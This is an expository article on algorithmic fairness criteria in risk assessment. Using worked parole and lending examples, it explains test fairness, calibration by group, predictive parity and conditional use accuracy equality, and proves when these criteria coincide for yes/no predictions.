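# Test fairness and conditional use accuracy equality: when equal calibration across groups means equal predictive value

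## Scores, yes/no predictions and the names of the criteria

A score is test-fair when people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group. For example, if six in ten of the men who score 7 go on to commit another crime, then so do six in ten of the women who score 7. When a prediction has only two values, such as "will repay" and "will default", the matching condition is conditional use accuracy equality. It requires the share of "yes" predictions that are correct to be the same in every group, and likewise the share of "no" predictions that are correct. For yes/no predictions the two conditions are equivalent, and both are cases of a more general property that statisticians call sufficiency.

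The conditions belong to the study of algorithmic fairness, which compares how predictive systems in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice perform for different social groups. Psychologists working on school and employment tests had developed most of the ideas by 1976. Computer scientists and criminologists took them up again around 2016, during a dispute over whether COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, was biased against black people. There is also a philosophical question about what the condition is worth. One proposal is that it expresses luck egalitarianism, the view that people's prospects may differ because of things they are responsible for, but not because of luck.

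### A parole example

Suppose a parole board wants to know who will fail on parole, meaning that the police will arrest them again. The outcome, $Y$, is 1 for a person who fails and 0 for a person who succeeds. The group, $A$, is sex. A risk tool gives each prisoner a score, $S$, which is higher when failure looks likelier. If the board needs a plain answer, it can pick a cut-off and treat every score above it as a prediction of failure. That turns the score into a yes/no prediction, $\hat Y$, with 1 for "will fail" and 0 for "will succeed". (COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists who criticised it used a cut-off of 4.)

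Each group has a base rate, the share who actually fail, and a selection rate, the share predicted to fail. The term "selection" comes from hiring and admissions, where people want a "yes", but here a "yes" is a prediction of failure.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, a survey by a criminologist and four computer scientists, worked through invented counts of this kind. These are their 1,500 men:

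| | Predicted to fail ($\hat Y=1$) | Predicted to succeed ($\hat Y=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed ($Y=1$) | 600 true positives | 400 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Succeeded ($Y=0$) | 200 false positives | 300 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |

The base rate is 1,000/1,500, or 67%, and the selection rate is 800/1,500, or 53%. Four more rates come from the same table, and the choice of denominator for each is central to the whole subject.

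Each column gives a predictive value. Of the 800 men predicted to fail, 600 failed, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 75%. Of the 700 predicted to succeed, 300 succeeded, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 43%. The other 400 failed, so the false omission rate is 57%.

The rows give the error rates. Of the 500 men who succeeded, 200 were predicted to fail, a false positive rate of 40%. Of the 1,000 who failed, 400 were predicted to succeed, a false negative rate of 40%.

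So the same 600 men are 75% of one total and 60% of another. A predictive value is calculated among people who received the same prediction, while an error rate is calculated among people who had the same outcome. People easily confuse the two in ordinary speech ("the tool is wrong about men 40% of the time") and can end up arguing about different numbers.

The table below compares the men with other groups. Berk and colleagues' 1,000 women have 300 true positives, 200 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives. The third row shows the men after Berk and colleagues retuned the predictions, changing the prediction for 200 of the men who failed from "succeed" to "fail". The last row is another invented group of 1,000 people, which is not in their paper.

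| | Base rate | Selection rate | PPV | NPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Men | 67% | 53% | 75% | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| Men, retuned | 67% | 67% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Further group | 45% | 25% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 67% |

Women and men have identical error rates but quite different predictive values, although the two sets of counts differ only in that twice as many men as women fail. Berk and colleagues note that if a prediction of success helps a prisoner to get out, some would say that the errors unfairly favour men, because 57% of the men predicted to succeed fail anyway, compared with 40% of the women. Retuning brings the men's NPV into line with the women's, but it also pushes the PPVs further apart and makes the false negative rates unequal.

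Could some other retuning of the men's predictions match the women's on both predictive values? Not with these numbers. A group's base rate is an average of the failure rates in its two columns, weighted by the selection rate:

$$\text{base rate} = \text{selection rate}\times \text{PPV} + (1-\text{selection rate})\times(1-\text{NPV}).$$

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) builds its geometry of achievable predictions on this identity. The women in the two columns fail at rates of 60% and 40%. No mixture of those rates gives 67%, so the women's predictions would have to change too. The further group, with a base rate of 45%, can match the women's rates exactly, with 250 predicted failures, of whom 150 fail, and 750 predicted successes, of whom 450 succeed, but its error rates are very different from the women's.

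### The definitions

The criteria share the idea of conditional independence. Suppose a parole officer knows only the prediction for a prisoner. If learning the prisoner's sex would not change her estimate of the chance of failure, whether the prediction is failure or success, then outcome and group are independent given the prediction. They are not independent in the example from Berk and colleagues, where the chance of failure among prisoners predicted to fail is 75% for men and 60% for women.

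This condition is written $Y \perp A \mid \hat Y$, which reads "$Y$ is independent of $A$ given $\hat Y$". Men and women may fail at different overall rates, as long as the predictions account for the whole difference. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of a widely used textbook on fairness in machine learning, call the condition sufficiency, because once the prediction is known, group membership adds nothing to a forecast of the outcome.

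Swapping the outcome and the prediction gives $\hat Y \perp A \mid Y$, which means that among people with the same outcome, group membership gives no information about the prediction. This is error rate balance, and the women and the men before retuning satisfy it.

In the table, $a$ and $b$ stand for any two groups.

| Criterion | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Test fairness | $P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=b)$ for every score $s$ | calibration; being well-calibrated; matching conditional frequencies; freedom from predictive bias |
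| Calibration by group | $P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a)=s$ for every score $s$ and group $a$ | calibration within groups; group-calibration; well-calibration |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=b)$ | equal PPV; equal precision; outcome test |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | $P(Y=y\mid \hat Y=y,A=a)=P(Y=y\mid \hat Y=y,A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | predictive value parity; "predictive parity" in authors who require equal NPV as well; equal probability and its converse |
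| Sufficiency | $Y\perp A\mid S$ for a score, $Y\perp A\mid \hat Y$ for a yes/no prediction | "predictive parity" or "group-calibration", used loosely |
| Error rate balance | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | equalized odds; separation; conditional procedure accuracy equality; absence of disparate mistreatment |

Calibration by group requires test fairness, and it also requires that each score equal the probability of the outcome for people with that score. Suppose 45% of the men and 45% of the women with a score of 7 fail. The score is test-fair at 7, but calibration by group would require the label to be 0.45 rather than 7 or 0.7. The difference is small in practice, because anyone who knows the outcome rates can relabel a test-fair score so that it is calibrated by group.

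Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use the stronger version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They describe it as requiring that scores "mean what they claim to mean" within each group. They want this because, if a score of 7 went with a higher chance of failure for men than for women, a judge who saw the score would have a motive to consider the defendant's sex as well, and to treat two people with the same score differently.

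### Where "test" and "use" come from

The word "test" in "test fairness" means a school or employment test. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, took the condition from educational and psychological testing and applied it to scores that predict reoffending. Testing specialists say that a test that meets this condition is free from predictive bias. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, define such bias as a difference between groups in the regression equations that predict performance. An admission test has predictive bias if the same score predicts a lower college grade average for black students than for white students, whatever the two groups' average scores.

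*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the idea to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher. In 1966, two years after the Civil Rights Act, Cleary proposed calling a test biased against a subgroup if a single regression line fitted to everybody predicted results that were consistently too high or too low for the subgroup's members. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for black students than they went on to get. Cleary's criterion does not exactly match test fairness in general, because it concerns a fitted line rather than the outcome rate at every score. Hutchinson and Mitchell say the match is exact when scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution.

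The yes/no criteria are nearly as old. Robert Linn stated equal PPV in 1973 but did not recommend it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal PPV together with equal NPV, which they called "equal probability and its converse", and did not recommend that either. This combination got the name conditional use accuracy equality four decades later.

Berk and colleagues coined the name "conditional use accuracy equality". They classify errors by whether the calculation starts from the outcome or the prediction. They call error rates "conditional procedure" errors because these start from the known outcome and describe how well the procedure sorts people. Predictive values start from the prediction. A parole board has a prediction but no outcome on the day of the hearing, and in their words "this is how risk assessments are used in the field". They considered borrowing names from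 statistics, such as the false omission rate, but decided against it because those names come from hypothesis testing and there is no hypothesis here to test. The word "use" refers to the position of the official who acts on the prediction. It doesn't follow that the prisoner should care more about predictive values than about error rates. Someone who would have succeeded on parole but stayed in prison may well care about the false positive rate instead.

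### How the names slip

Papers in this literature use the names of these criteria inconsistently, so the formula is worth checking each time. Berk and colleagues complained in a 2017 footnote that Chouldechova had described equal conditional use accuracy as "well-calibrated". The 2016 draft they cited defines a "test-fair (well-calibrated)" score and then moves directly to the PPV of the yes/no prediction cut from that score, as if equal calibration guaranteed equal PPV. In a February 2017 revision, Chouldechova (2017) called the condition on the score "calibration" and equal PPV at a cut-off "predictive parity", and warned that a score can have the first property without the second.

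"Calibration" had by then acquired two meanings, because Kleinberg and colleagues were using it for the stronger condition that the outcome rate equals the score. In *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018), a catalogue of some twenty criteria, Verma and Rubin called the weaker condition "test-fairness" and the stronger one "well-calibration". However, Chouldechova had already used "well-calibrated" as a synonym for test-fair.

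The meaning of "predictive parity" varies even more. Two papers from 2026, *FairBED* and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use it for equal PPV alone. Benger and Ligett (2026) use it for equal PPV and equal false omission rates together, noting in a footnote that other authors don't. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) gives the name to a formula for equal NPV.

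That last use is probably less careless than it looks, because "positive" can mean either the outcome the system is meant to detect or a favorable outcome. In a parole case, the positive outcome is failure. In Verma and Rubin's running example, a loan model trained on a standard German dataset of 1,000 applicants, it is a good credit record. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 turns every PPV into an NPV.

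Because predictive parity compares only PPV, whether the loan model satisfies it can depend on which outcome is coded as positive. Verma and Rubin compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Among applicants whom the model classed as good risks, 73% of the men and 74% of the women really were, and Verma and Rubin counted predictive parity as satisfied. Among applicants classed as bad risks, the classification was right for 49% of the men and 63% of the women, so conditional use accuracy equality fails. If Verma and Rubin had coded bad credit as the positive outcome, which is fairly common in work on default, the same predictions would have failed predictive parity too. Conditional use accuracy equality doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice of label, because it requires both predictive values to be equal across groups.

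The scores behind those predictions fit the pattern. Verma and Rubin sorted applicants into eleven bins by predicted probability of good credit. From about 0.5 upwards, men and women in the same bin had good credit at similar rates. In the 0.1 bin, 100% of men and 30% of women had good credit, so test fairness held at the top of the scale but failed at the bottom. The paper doesn't report how many people were in each bin, so the 100% may be based on very few men.

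The term "conditional use accuracy equality" is clumsy, but its meaning has stayed more consistent than those of competing terms. The current R function *eval_cond_acc_equality*, documented on RDocumentation, takes predicted probabilities and a cut-off (0.5 by default). It returns PPV and NPV for each of two groups, with a confidence interval for each difference between the groups.

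## The proof that test fairness and equal predictive values coincide for yes/no predictions

A yes/no prediction is a score with only two values, so the equivalence almost follows from applying the definition of test fairness first to people predicted to fail and then to people predicted to succeed. The proof also needs a short argument to connect test fairness, which compares groups with each other, to sufficiency, which compares each group with everyone who received the same prediction.

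### The proof

Sufficiency for a yes/no prediction is the condition

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=\hat y,\,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=\hat y)$$

for both predictions $\hat y$ and every group $a$. The left side is the failure rate among members of group $a$ who received the prediction, and the right side is the failure rate among all who received it. Stating the condition for $Y=1$ is enough, because the chance of $Y=0$ is one minus the chance of $Y=1$. Suppose for now that every group includes people with each prediction, so that all of these rates exist.

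Two substitutions lead from sufficiency to equal predictive values:

1. Put in $\hat y=1$. The left side becomes $P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,A=a)$, the PPV of group $a$. The right side, $P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1)$, does not depend on $a$. Every group's PPV equals this one number, so the PPVs are equal.
2. Put in $\hat y=0$. The left side becomes the false omission rate of group $a$, and the right side is again the same for every group. Subtracting both sides from one turns the left side into the group's NPV, so the NPVs are equal.

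Now run the steps backwards. Suppose every group has the same PPV, $p$, and the same NPV, $n$. The failure rate among all people predicted to fail is an average of the groups' PPVs, weighted by each group's share of those people:

$$P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1)=\sum_a P(A=a\mid\hat Y=1)\,P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,A=a)=p\sum_a P(A=a\mid\hat Y=1)=p.$$

The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, which all equal $p$, so it also equals $p$. Each group's rate therefore matches the overall rate, which is sufficiency for $\hat y=1$. For $\hat y=0$, the same calculation gives $1-n$ for both the group rates and the overall rate. The prediction takes only these two values, so the proof is complete.

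Benger and Ligett state the equivalence in both directions. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann's *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2024) states only that sufficiency implies equal PPV and NPV. An auditor who already trusts a prediction would need this direction.

The converse depends on the prediction having only two values. A COMPAS score has ten, so test fairness requires ten equalities between any two groups, and each of the two predictive values at a cut-off is an average over several scores. Those averages can differ between groups even when all ten equalities hold.

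Equal PPV is half of the condition. It comes from the line of the proof with $\hat y=1$, equal NPV comes from the line with $\hat y=0$, and neither line implies the other. Berk and colleagues make this point when they describe Chouldechova's criterion as the same as theirs but only for the outcome labelled "positive".

### The parole tables again

The first two rows below show Berk and colleagues' predictions for men, after retuning, and for women. A prediction of failure still counts as "positive". The third row shows a new set of predictions for the same 1,000 women, 500 of whom fail.

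| | Predicted to fail | Of these, failed | Predicted to succeed | Of these, failed | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, retuned | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 80% | 60% |
| Women | 500 | 300 | 500 | 200 | 60% | 60% |
| Women, new predictions | 250 | 200 | 750 | 300 | 80% | 60% |

Retuning made the men's NPV equal to the women's, but their PPVs still differ, so only the NPV half of the condition holds. After a prediction of success, a parole officer learns nothing more from the prisoner's sex, but sex is still informative after a prediction of failure. Of the 1,500 men and women predicted to fail, 1,100 (73%) do. The officer's estimate of the chance of failure should rise from 73% to 80% if the prisoner is a man and fall to 60% if the prisoner is a woman.

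The new predictions for women supply the other half. There is no freedom in how many women they can flag. Rearranging the identity that links base rate, selection rate and predictive values, Benger and Ligett get

$$\text{selection rate}=\frac{\text{base rate}-(1-\text{NPV})}{\text{PPV}-(1-\text{NPV})}.$$

With a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 60%, this is $0.10/0.40$, or 25%, so the tool must predict failure for 250 women. Among men and women together, 1,000 of the 1,250 predicted to fail then fail (80%), as do 500 of the 1,250 predicted to succeed (40%). The rates are the same within each sex, so sex adds nothing to the prediction.

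To make this change, a real tool would have to divide the 500 women it originally predicted to fail into 250 who fail at a rate of 80% and 250 who fail at a rate of 40%, then switch the second 250 to "succeed". This requires information about the women that the original yes/no prediction doesn't contain. If the tool bases its predictions on a finer score, that score may contain the information, and here using it would also raise the number of correct predictions for women from 600 to 650. But the change leaves the error rates far apart, with the tool now missing 60% of the women who fail and 20% of the men who fail.

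Equal PPV alone is a weaker condition than test fairness. Suppose the tool flags just 50 women, of whom 40 fail. The PPV is 80%, as for the men, but 460 of the other 950 women fail, so the false omission rate is 48% for women and 40% for men. A woman predicted to succeed is then more likely to fail than a man predicted to succeed, and comparing only PPVs would not reveal this difference.

### Groups that receive only one prediction

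The proof assumed that each group contains both predictions. Suppose instead that the tool predicts success for every woman. The women's PPV is then zero divided by zero, so it can't be compared with the men's. The women's false omission rate is their base rate, 50%. Sufficiency can still be checked, because it applies only to combinations of prediction and group that occur. It requires the women's false omission rate to equal the men's, and it fails because the men's rate after retuning is 40%.

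A tool could predict failure for every man and success for every woman. This satisfies sufficiency because the prediction already reveals the prisoner's sex, so learning the sex separately adds no information. But each predictive value is defined for only one sex, so whether conditional use accuracy equality holds depends on how undefined values are treated. Benger and Ligett avoid such cases by stating the equivalence for predictions that are not constant. The sex-only prediction varies across the whole population, so the restriction must apply within each group to exclude it.

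Berk and colleagues leniently count conditional use accuracy equality as satisfied in an example where the tool predicts failure for everybody, even though the NPV is then undefined. The example has 500 men and 50 women, with a base rate of 80% in both groups, so the PPV is 80% in both. When they raise the men's base rate to 83%, the men's PPV rises to 83% and the equality fails. A prediction that is the same for everybody carries no information, so it is sufficient exactly when the base rates are equal.

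A random prediction can also meet the condition. In another of their examples, the tool predicts failure with a probability of 30% for each person, regardless of anything known about them. The base rate is 80% for both sexes, so both have a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 20%. The prediction is useless, but it fully meets the condition because both rates are defined and equal across the sexes.

### Relabelling a many-valued score

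For scores with more than two values, calibration by group implies sufficiency. If every group's outcome rate at a score equals the score, then all groups have the same rate at that score, and the averaging step from the proof gives sufficiency.

Proving the converse requires relabeling the scores. Suppose a score is sufficient, but its values are not probabilities. Let $\ell(s)=P(Y=1\mid S=s)$ be the observed outcome rate among people who score $s$, and replace every $s$ with $\ell(s)$. Members of one group with the new label $t$ may have had different original scores, but each of those scores had an overall outcome rate of $t$. By sufficiency, each also had that rate within the group. Together, these members therefore have an outcome rate of $t$, as calibration by group requires.

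For example, suppose scores of 5, 6 and 7 have failure rates of 30%, 45% and 45% among both men and women. Relabelling each score with its failure rate gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45, so the old 6 and 7 merge. Relabelling can also change the order of scores, because sufficiency does not require a higher score to go with a higher risk. A score of 8 with a failure rate of 40% would move below 6.

Sufficiency lets one list of labels serve both sexes. If a 7 meant a 45% risk for men and a 30% risk for women, an analyst could relabel the score only by looking up each prisoner's sex, which would produce a different score with sex as an input.

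A yes/no prediction works the same way. If we take the retuned predictions for men and the new predictions for women, replacing "will fail" with 0.8 and "will succeed" with 0.4 gives a two-valued score that is calibrated by group.

### Why the true probability is calibrated by group

Imagine a score equal to the true chance of the outcome given everything on a person's file, $X$, and the person's group:

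$$f^B(x,a)=P(Y=1\mid X=x,\,A=a).$$

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) that this score is always calibrated by group, and therefore sufficient. The proof uses the tower property, the rule that averaging within small cells and then across them gives the overall average. For example, women whose true probability is 0.3 may have very different records, but 30% of the women with each of those records fail, so 30% of all these women fail.

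The reasoning holds for any choice of groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, the requirement that a score be calibrated on many, possibly overlapping, groups at once. The true probability meets this requirement for every collection of groups.

The reasoning also doesn't require much information about each person. Liu and colleagues show that the true probability given the group and any summary of the file, however crude, is also calibrated by group. In the extreme case, everyone in a group gets the same score, the group's base rate, so each man in the parole example gets 0.67 and each woman 0.50. This score is calibrated and sufficient, but Liu and colleagues call it pathological.

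The group must be among the inputs or recoverable from them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a woman is usually less likely to reoffend violently than a man with a comparable record. A risk score that ignores sex can therefore systematically overestimate women's risk, which is why some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools.

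For example, suppose 300 men and 100 women have identical files, and 180 of the men (60%) and 40 of the women (40%) fail. The best score that ignores sex is the overall rate, 220 out of 400, or 0.55. This is right for the whole group, but 5 points too low for the men and 15 points too high for the women. The error is larger for the women because there are fewer of them, so the overall rate is closer to the men's. Becker and colleagues describe this effect as the lower-risk group bearing the burden of the higher-risk group.

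Leaving out the group does not harm calibration by group if the rest of the file reveals the group, as when the file names the prison and each prison holds only one sex. It also does no harm if men and women with the same file fail at the same rate. Otherwise, the scores are generally not calibrated by group, although errors for different kinds of file can occasionally cancel among people with the same score.

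### From true probabilities to trained models

Machine learning usually aims to estimate the true probabilities, which nobody knows. A training procedure searches a class of models for the one with the lowest average loss on past cases, where the loss is a penalty such as the squared difference between the score and the outcome. If a score is miscalibrated for some group, correcting it would lower the loss. In the example, replacing 0.55 with 0.60 for the men and 0.40 for the women lowers the average squared loss by 0.0075.

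This holds generally. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the correction procedure from the 2017 paper on multicalibration can make any score multicalibrated while only lowering its squared loss, though the model becomes more complicated. So if the class of models includes the corrected score, a procedure that finds the lowest loss in that class should produce a calibrated score even when calibration is not an explicit goal.

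Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a bound. They measure departures from the two conditions by

$$\text{sufficiency gap}=\mathbb E\,\big|P(Y=1\mid S)-P(Y=1\mid S,A)\big|,\qquad \text{calibration gap}=\mathbb E\,\big|S-P(Y=1\mid S,A)\big|,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over people. The sufficiency gap is thus the amount by which learning someone's group would shift the estimate of their risk, on average. For Berk and colleagues' original men and women it is 7.7 percentage points. Retuning the men brings it down to 5.3 points, and the new predictions for women bring it to zero.

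Let $\varepsilon$ be a score's excess loss, meaning its average loss minus that of the true probability $f^B$. Liu and colleagues prove that neither gap can exceed $4\sqrt{\varepsilon/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ depends on the loss function and is 1 for squared loss.

The square root is easy to derive for squared loss, where the excess loss is the average of $(S-f^B)^2$. Among people with a given score and group, the outcome rate is the average of $f^B$, so the calibration gap is at most the average of $|S-f^B|$. That average is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, because an average distance never exceeds the root of the average squared distance. In the example with 400 identical files, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0075 and its root is 0.087, while the calibration gap is 0.075.

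With an excess loss of 0.0001, the theorem limits the gaps to 4 percentage points, but with an excess loss of 0.01 the limit is 40 points, which excludes very little. An analyst can't calculate the excess loss $\varepsilon$ from data, because that would require the true probabilities. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. The limit on the gap within a single group is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/\kappa}$ divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, so it is about seven times looser for a group that makes up 1% of the population than for one that makes up half.

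The weakness extends beyond the proof. Liu and colleagues constructed prediction problems in which a model trained on $n$ cases has an excess loss of order $1/n$ but gaps of order $1/\sqrt n$. No other way of fitting a score of the same form does substantially better on these problems. A hundred times as much data therefore shrinks the gaps only tenfold. When they varied the size of the smallest group, how quickly the gaps shrank depended on the number of its members in the training data.

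For squared loss, they also split the excess loss into three parts. The first comes from having too few training cases, and the second from a class of models too simple to represent the best score. Both can shrink with more data and more flexible models. The third is the variation in true risk between groups among people with identical files. It accounts for the whole 0.0075 in the example, and more data can't remove it while the file leaves out the group.

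### How close ordinary training comes

Liu and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, which has 14 demographic features for 48,842 people and records whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest prediction models, to 80% of the data with no fairness constraint. They then sorted people into tenths by score and compared the share of high earners across groups. When the inputs included sex and race, the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth. Without them, the score was slightly less well calibrated but the intervals still overlapped, presumably because the other features contain much of the same information. Results were also close for groups defined by age, education, working hours or combinations of features.

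Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, since a small group has a wide interval, which overlaps with almost any other. The experiments that varied training conditions are better evidence. As Liu and colleagues added training cases, the loss and the sufficiency gap both fell, and the gap for race approached zero. When they removed features or constrained the model more tightly, both rose. The gap in error rates did not shrink as they added data.

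They conclude that calibration by group is an appropriate notion of fairness only where one would expect unconstrained machine learning, given enough data, to be fair. The descriptive part of this is hard to dispute. If a well-built model tends to satisfy the condition anyway, passing shows mainly that the model is well built and that its inputs carry the relevant group information.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), the largest study on this question, applies a stricter standard. It used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as seniors or black women. The researchers measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group after ordinary training and again after adding a correction step, and ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

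On the tabular data, which are the closest to lending and parole files, the correction did not reduce the worst group's error for simple neural networks. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated for each group too. The correction did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and larger image and language models, though the largest language models tested had 90 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Standard recalibration methods that ignore groups, such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression, sometimes did nearly as well as the specialised algorithms.

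Part of the explanation may be that Hansen and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of data, so cases held back for correction could not be used to train the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the finding this way and limits it to some benchmark tasks, where training a model for ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than splitting the data between training and later correction.

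Other experiments found the opposite. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that minimising the loss often fails to produce multicalibration by itself, and that a correction step based on small decision trees reliably restores it. The conflicting results concern calibration across many overlapping groups at once. A model can be miscalibrated for one small group and still come close to sufficiency for sex alone, which is all the parole board's comparison of men and women requires.

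## Calibrated scores whose predictive values differ above a cut-off

Even if a score is exactly calibrated for men and for women, the predictions that the parole board makes by applying a cut-off to it can have different predictive values for the two sexes.

Chouldechova's 2016 draft called it "easily verified" that a test-fair score has equal PPVs across groups above a cut-off. She then used an identity that relates error rates to the PPV and the base rate, and concluded that a test-fair score must have unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. In her 2017 correction, she explained that the PPVs of a test-fair score can differ because the groups' scores may be distributed differently, but that they are equal if the score has only two values.

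Her result about error rates still held, because she now assumed equal PPVs directly instead of deriving them from test fairness. But calibration was no longer enough to show that a real tool had equal PPVs, so she also checked COMPAS's PPVs at each cut-off.

In *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) still found "some confusion in the literature" about how test fairness and conditional use accuracy equality relate, and addressed it with a derivation much like the one below.

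### PPV as an average score

Take a score that is calibrated by group and a cut-off $t$. The PPV of group $a$ is the failure rate among its members who score above $t$. We can split those members up by score and average the failure rates:

$$\text{PPV}_a=\sum_{s>t}P(S=s\mid S>t,A=a)\,P(Y=1\mid S=s,A=a).$$

Calibration by group makes the second factor equal to $s$, so

$$\text{PPV}_a=\sum_{s>t}P(S=s\mid S>t,A=a)\;s=\mathbb E[S\mid S>t,A=a].$$

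So a group's PPV is the average score of its members above the cut-off. In the same way, its false omission rate is the average score of its members at or below the cut-off. Calibration fixes what each score means, but it puts no limit on how many men and how many women get each score, and the average depends on that too. (For a score that is test-fair but not calibrated, replace each score with its outcome rate and the argument is the same.)

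Here is an example with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.5. The people are invented.

| Score | Men | Of these, failed | Women | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 400 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 1,000 | 430 |

The score is calibrated for both sexes. The tool predicts failure for 500 women, of whom 80% score 0.6 and 20% score 0.9, so their PPV is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.9=0.66$. It also predicts failure for 500 men, of whom 20% score 0.6 and 80% score 0.9, so their PPV is 0.84. The NPV is 0.8 for both sexes, but only because everyone below the cut-off has the same score.

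Moving the cut-off to 0.7 makes the NPVs differ instead of the PPVs. Only people who score 0.9 are now predicted to fail, so the PPV is 90% for both sexes. The people predicted to succeed score either 0.2 or 0.6, and among them, a much larger share of women than men score 0.6. The NPV is therefore 73% for men and 62% for women.

A parole officer who sees a prisoner's exact score does not also need the prisoner's sex to judge the risk. If she sees only that the score is above 0.5, sex becomes informative because it helps her estimate the exact score, which is probably 0.9 for a man and 0.6 for a woman.

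Applying a common cut-off to a score preserves error rate balance but can break sufficiency. Benger and Ligett point out that if a score is independent of group among people with the same outcome, then so is anything computed from the score, including a decision based on a common cut-off. Sufficiency conditions on the score itself, which a cut-off replaces with something coarser. Benger and Ligett note that even the true probability of the outcome generally gives unequal predictive values across groups after a single cut-off.

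### What affects the size of the gap

The PPV of a calibrated score can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. Suppose 600, 100 and 300 men score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the corresponding numbers of women are 450, 450 and 100. In both groups, 450 of 1,000 people fail. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PPV is 82.5% for men and 65.5% for women.

Equal selection rates don't guarantee equal predictive values either. The tool in the table predicts failure for half of each sex, and its predictive values still differ. Garg and colleagues built a similar case from loan applications, with 100 people in each of two groups and 60 approvals in each. The PPVs were 67% and 58%. Their lowest score was 0.25, but 40% of the people with that score in each group would have repaid, so the score was test-fair without being calibrated by group. They observed that relabelling 0.25 as 0.4 would make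 it calibrated by group without changing any approvals, so meeting this stricter condition would not make the PPVs equal.

The range of scores on each side of the cut-off limits the gap. Both groups' PPVs lie between the lowest and highest scores above the cut-off, so they can't differ by more than the distance between those two scores. In the parole example, the PPVs can differ by at most 0.3 at a cut-off of 0.5 and can't differ at all at 0.7. Raising the cut-off reduces how much PPVs can differ but increases how much NPVs can, which is a reason to be suspicious of an audit that uses a high cut-off and reports only PPV.

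The gap in PPV can also be modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives figures for a constructed score that is calibrated in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common cut-off of 0.5, the PPVs are 73.1% and 68.5%. The reported error rates imply NPVs of roughly 72% and 80%, so the larger difference is again in NPV, which a comparison of PPVs leaves out.

An auditor who has the scores can find out whether a gap in PPV arises because the groups' scores are distributed differently or because the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a model which predicts as well as possible for every subgroup will not generally perform equally well in all of them, because the subgroups' risks are distributed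 differently. They therefore suggest supplementing the usual comparison with a weighted one. In the parole table, this means reweighting the women predicted to fail so that 20% of the total weight falls on those who score 0.6 and 80% on those who score 0.9, as among the men. The women's PPV then rises from 66% to 84% and the gap disappears. If a gap had remained, men and women with the same score would have had to fail at different rates.

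### Equal predictive values from a score that is not test-fair

The inference fails in the other direction as well. Suppose 600 people of each sex score 0.2, 200 score 0.6 and 200 score 0.9, with these outcomes:

| Score | Men who failed | Women who failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 of 600 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| 0.6 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| 0.9 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

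With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool predicts failure for 400 men and 400 women, and 300 of each 400 fail. Both PPVs are 75% and both NPVs are 80%, so conditional use accuracy equality holds. But the score is not test-fair, because it underestimates the risk for women who score 0.6 and overestimates it for women who score 0.9, and the two errors cancel in the average.

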